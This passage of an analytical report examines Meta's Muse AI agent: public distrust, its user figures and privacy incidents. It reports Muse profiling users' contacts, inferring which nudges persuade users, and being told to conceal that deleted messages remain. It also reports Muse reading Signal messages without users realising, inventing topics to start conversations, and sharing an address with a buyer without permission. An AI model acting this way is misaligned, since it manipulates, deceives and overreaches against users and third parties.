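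Others were impressed and uneasy at once. The Verge's review, summarised in AInauten's *Meta’s Muse AI works and creeps me out*, found that shopping, email and trip planning mostly worked. In *Can Muse make us forget the metaverse?* (2026), the technology columnist Casey Newton thought Meta might be getting ahead of itself. Dellinger was openly hostile in *Don’t Believe His Lies* (2026), complaining that Meta was enjoying "a little reputational renaissance" and that Jolly, the agent's furry mascot, was helping people forget what the company had done with their data.

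*4 major reasons you won't catch me using Meta's Muse* (Grush, 2026) is a clear example of distrust changing behaviour. Grush loves the idea of an AI that works quietly in the background, but finds current AI hard to trust and Muse even harder. Grush is the kind of person the Irish Times column had in mind, someone who wants the product but refuses it largely because of who makes it. Reviewers are unusual, though, since they think about privacy for a living, and those who grant access may do so because they need something to write about.

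### How many people use it, and for what

Muse grew quickly. Time's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) reported four million users and more than five million downloads on 6 October. A Reuters investigation, *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026), put downloads at more than ten million by 18 November and called Muse one of the fastest-growing apps on record.

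| Step | Published figure | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Downloading the app | More than 10 million by mid-November | Curiosity, advertising and a free plan |
| Setting up an account | More than 10 million in the US and Canada by 21 October | The same, and people can use Muse in WhatsApp or on the web without the app |
| Using it on a given day | About a quarter of those with accounts | Usefulness, habit and unprompted messages from Muse |
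| Connecting email and a calendar | "Many", according to Zuckerberg | Users may not know how much Muse can see |
| Sharing payment cards or health data | None | |

Ten million people had set up Muse after six weeks, and a quarter of them, or 2.5 million, used it each day. The United States and Canada have roughly 300 million adults, so about 3 per cent had set it up. That is a great success for a new app, but many of the other 97 per cent could have refused because of Meta's reputation.

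Growth alone can't show that distrust made no difference, because nobody knows how many people would have used the same agent from another company. Suppose 20 million people would have set it up if a company with an average reputation had released it. Distrust would then have kept half of them away, even though Meta could still announce ten million users.

Meta's size helps it attract users despite distrust of the company, and may have mattered more than its reputation. Paul noted that Meta promoted Muse heavily to the 3.6 billion people who use its apps, which few competitors could do. Bailo and Nicholls (2026), in *The Problem with the Ultimate Trust Meta’s Adorable AI Demands*, added that Muse went to the top of the app charts after Zuckerberg showed it off at a conference.

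A fair test would be to offer two groups of people the same agent, under Meta's name for one group and an unfamiliar name for the other. Researchers could then compare how many people installed it, still used it a month later, and connected their email. This would be quite easy with Muse Glimmer, since anyone may build an agent on it and name the agent whatever they like. If both groups installed the agent equally often but people who saw Meta's name were less likely to connect their email, distrust would be limiting what people let the agent access, not whether they install it.

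The most useful number Meta could publish is the share of users who have connected their email, since "many" could mean one in ten or nine in ten. Even that share would describe only people who had already decided to try an agent from Meta, and they presumably distrust the company less than those who stayed away.

### The profiles of users' contacts

In October two publications reported on how Muse uses the access it gets. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta’s Muse AI collects private user data*, relayed a Wired report that security researchers had found Muse extracting information about users' contacts. Two days later Time published its own analysis of Muse's internal instructions.

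According to Time, Muse keeps profiles of the user and of people she has mentioned in chats or who appear in messages and emails it has read, and updates them every hour. The profiles record how she met each person, what they have in common, their disputes, and the "tensions and alliances" in her social group. Muse also tries to infer goals she has "not said out loud" and which kinds of prompt get her to act. One example in its instructions describes a user who responds better to short nudges after 10 p.m.

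A Meta spokesperson did not dispute any of this, but said that Muse remembers what matters to its users, "including information about others that you choose to share", so that it can be a helpful assistant, and that users can tell it to forget things. Meta has a point about usefulness, since an agent planning a dinner party ought to know which guests have fallen out. But "choose to share" overstates how much users choose when they connect a mailbox containing ten years of other people's messages.

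Time also found that after Muse deletes what it learned from a message, the message itself may stay visible in the chat. Muse is instructed not to mention this.

Agents also pass on general lessons about what works, after removing names and other identifying details. Meta told Time that it uses these lessons to improve the product and that they don't go directly from one user's machine to another. So Meta can keep its promise to withhold the data from its advertising systems and still learn, from millions of people, when a nudge is most persuasive.

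Time could read the instructions because Meta lets users see them in Muse's file browser, which a Meta engineer encouraged people to explore. Few companies are as open about how their agents work, though Time doubted that most users knew about the file browser.

The report didn't noticeably slow Muse's growth. Fifteen days later, Zuckerberg announced the ten million accounts. Some readers may have disconnected their email or told Muse to forget a friend, but that total would still include them.

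Distrust of Meta hardly protects people who don't use Muse. Suppose a man avoids Meta's products on principle and emails his sister about his divorce. If she has connected her mailbox to her agent, it may add the divorce to its profile of him. Like the friends of the people who took the Facebook quiz, he has no setting he can change to prevent this.

### When people don't know what they have granted

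Paul reviewed more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described unwanted behaviour by Muse. One woman received a reminder from Muse to answer her sister's message on Signal, which is end-to-end encrypted and competes with WhatsApp. She called it "an extreme privacy violation" and was certain she had not given Muse access to other apps. A colleague then discovered that Muse had permission by default to read Android notifications, which can include the text of incoming messages.

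Paul reproduced the problem with help from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI. When the testers asked Muse for Signal messages on an Android phone, it took them from the notifications. On an Apple laptop, it used screenshots and Apple's accessibility tools for people with disabilities. The same requests failed on an iPhone (Constantin, 2026, *‘An extreme privacy violation’*). Signal's encryption was working as intended in all these cases. It protects messages in transit between phones but can't hide them from an agent that can read the screen.

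Other employees received bank balances that weren't theirs, or chats about a childcare request they had never made, and worried that Muse was mixing up accounts. A member of Meta's AI team said instead that built-in prompts push the agent to contact users between sessions, and that it had made up something to talk about. Paul could not establish which explanation was true. Meta called the cases "isolated incidents" and said that many were hallucinations it had already dealt with, and that Muse can reach other apps only with people's explicit permission.

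The Signal case casts doubt on that last claim as a description of what users understand. The woman may well have tapped "allow" during setup, but she didn't think she was sharing her sister's messages. As with the gift cards, the starting point probably determined the outcome. Meta's access figures would include her among the users who granted it, and her distrust had no effect until she found out.

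Two earlier stories raised similar concerns. In *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*, Constantin (2026) reported a user’s claim that Muse had agreed to a low price for something he was selling on Facebook Marketplace and sent the buyer to his building. Meta replied that Muse usually asks for permission. In *Meta is testing human callers behind its Muse AI agent, Reuters reports*, Stanciuc (2026) described internal posts showing that contractors had made some of the phone calls users requested through Muse. A person who is comfortable with software knowing about her medical appointment may be less comfortable with a stranger reading the details to the clinic.

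These cases bear on Zuckerberg's argument against common safety standards for the AI industry. According to Paul, he reasons that companies already have an incentive to build safe products because they need consumers' trust and want to avoid legal trouble. The need for trust is a weak incentive if people keep using a product they distrust, and weaker still if they don't know what it can see. So far, other companies have reacted more visibly than Muse's users. Apple changed its operating system in November to give people more control over what agents can see, after a magazine columnist accused Muse of reading private chats on a Mac. Some banks and retailers now block agents altogether.

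Three months after the launch, The Irish Times' *Would you let Meta’s new AI agent book your summer holiday?* (2026) found that "trust issues remain". Someone planning a holiday can choose how much to let Muse do. She can ask it to compare flights to Lisbon without revealing much about herself. To book one, she has to provide her name, her dates and a means of payment. If she wants Muse to deal with a cancelled flight while she sleeps, she has to let it read the airline's emails, and perhaps the rest of her inbox. If she distrusts Meta, she might happily let Muse compare flights but refuse to let it read her email, and Meta's account figures would include her either way.
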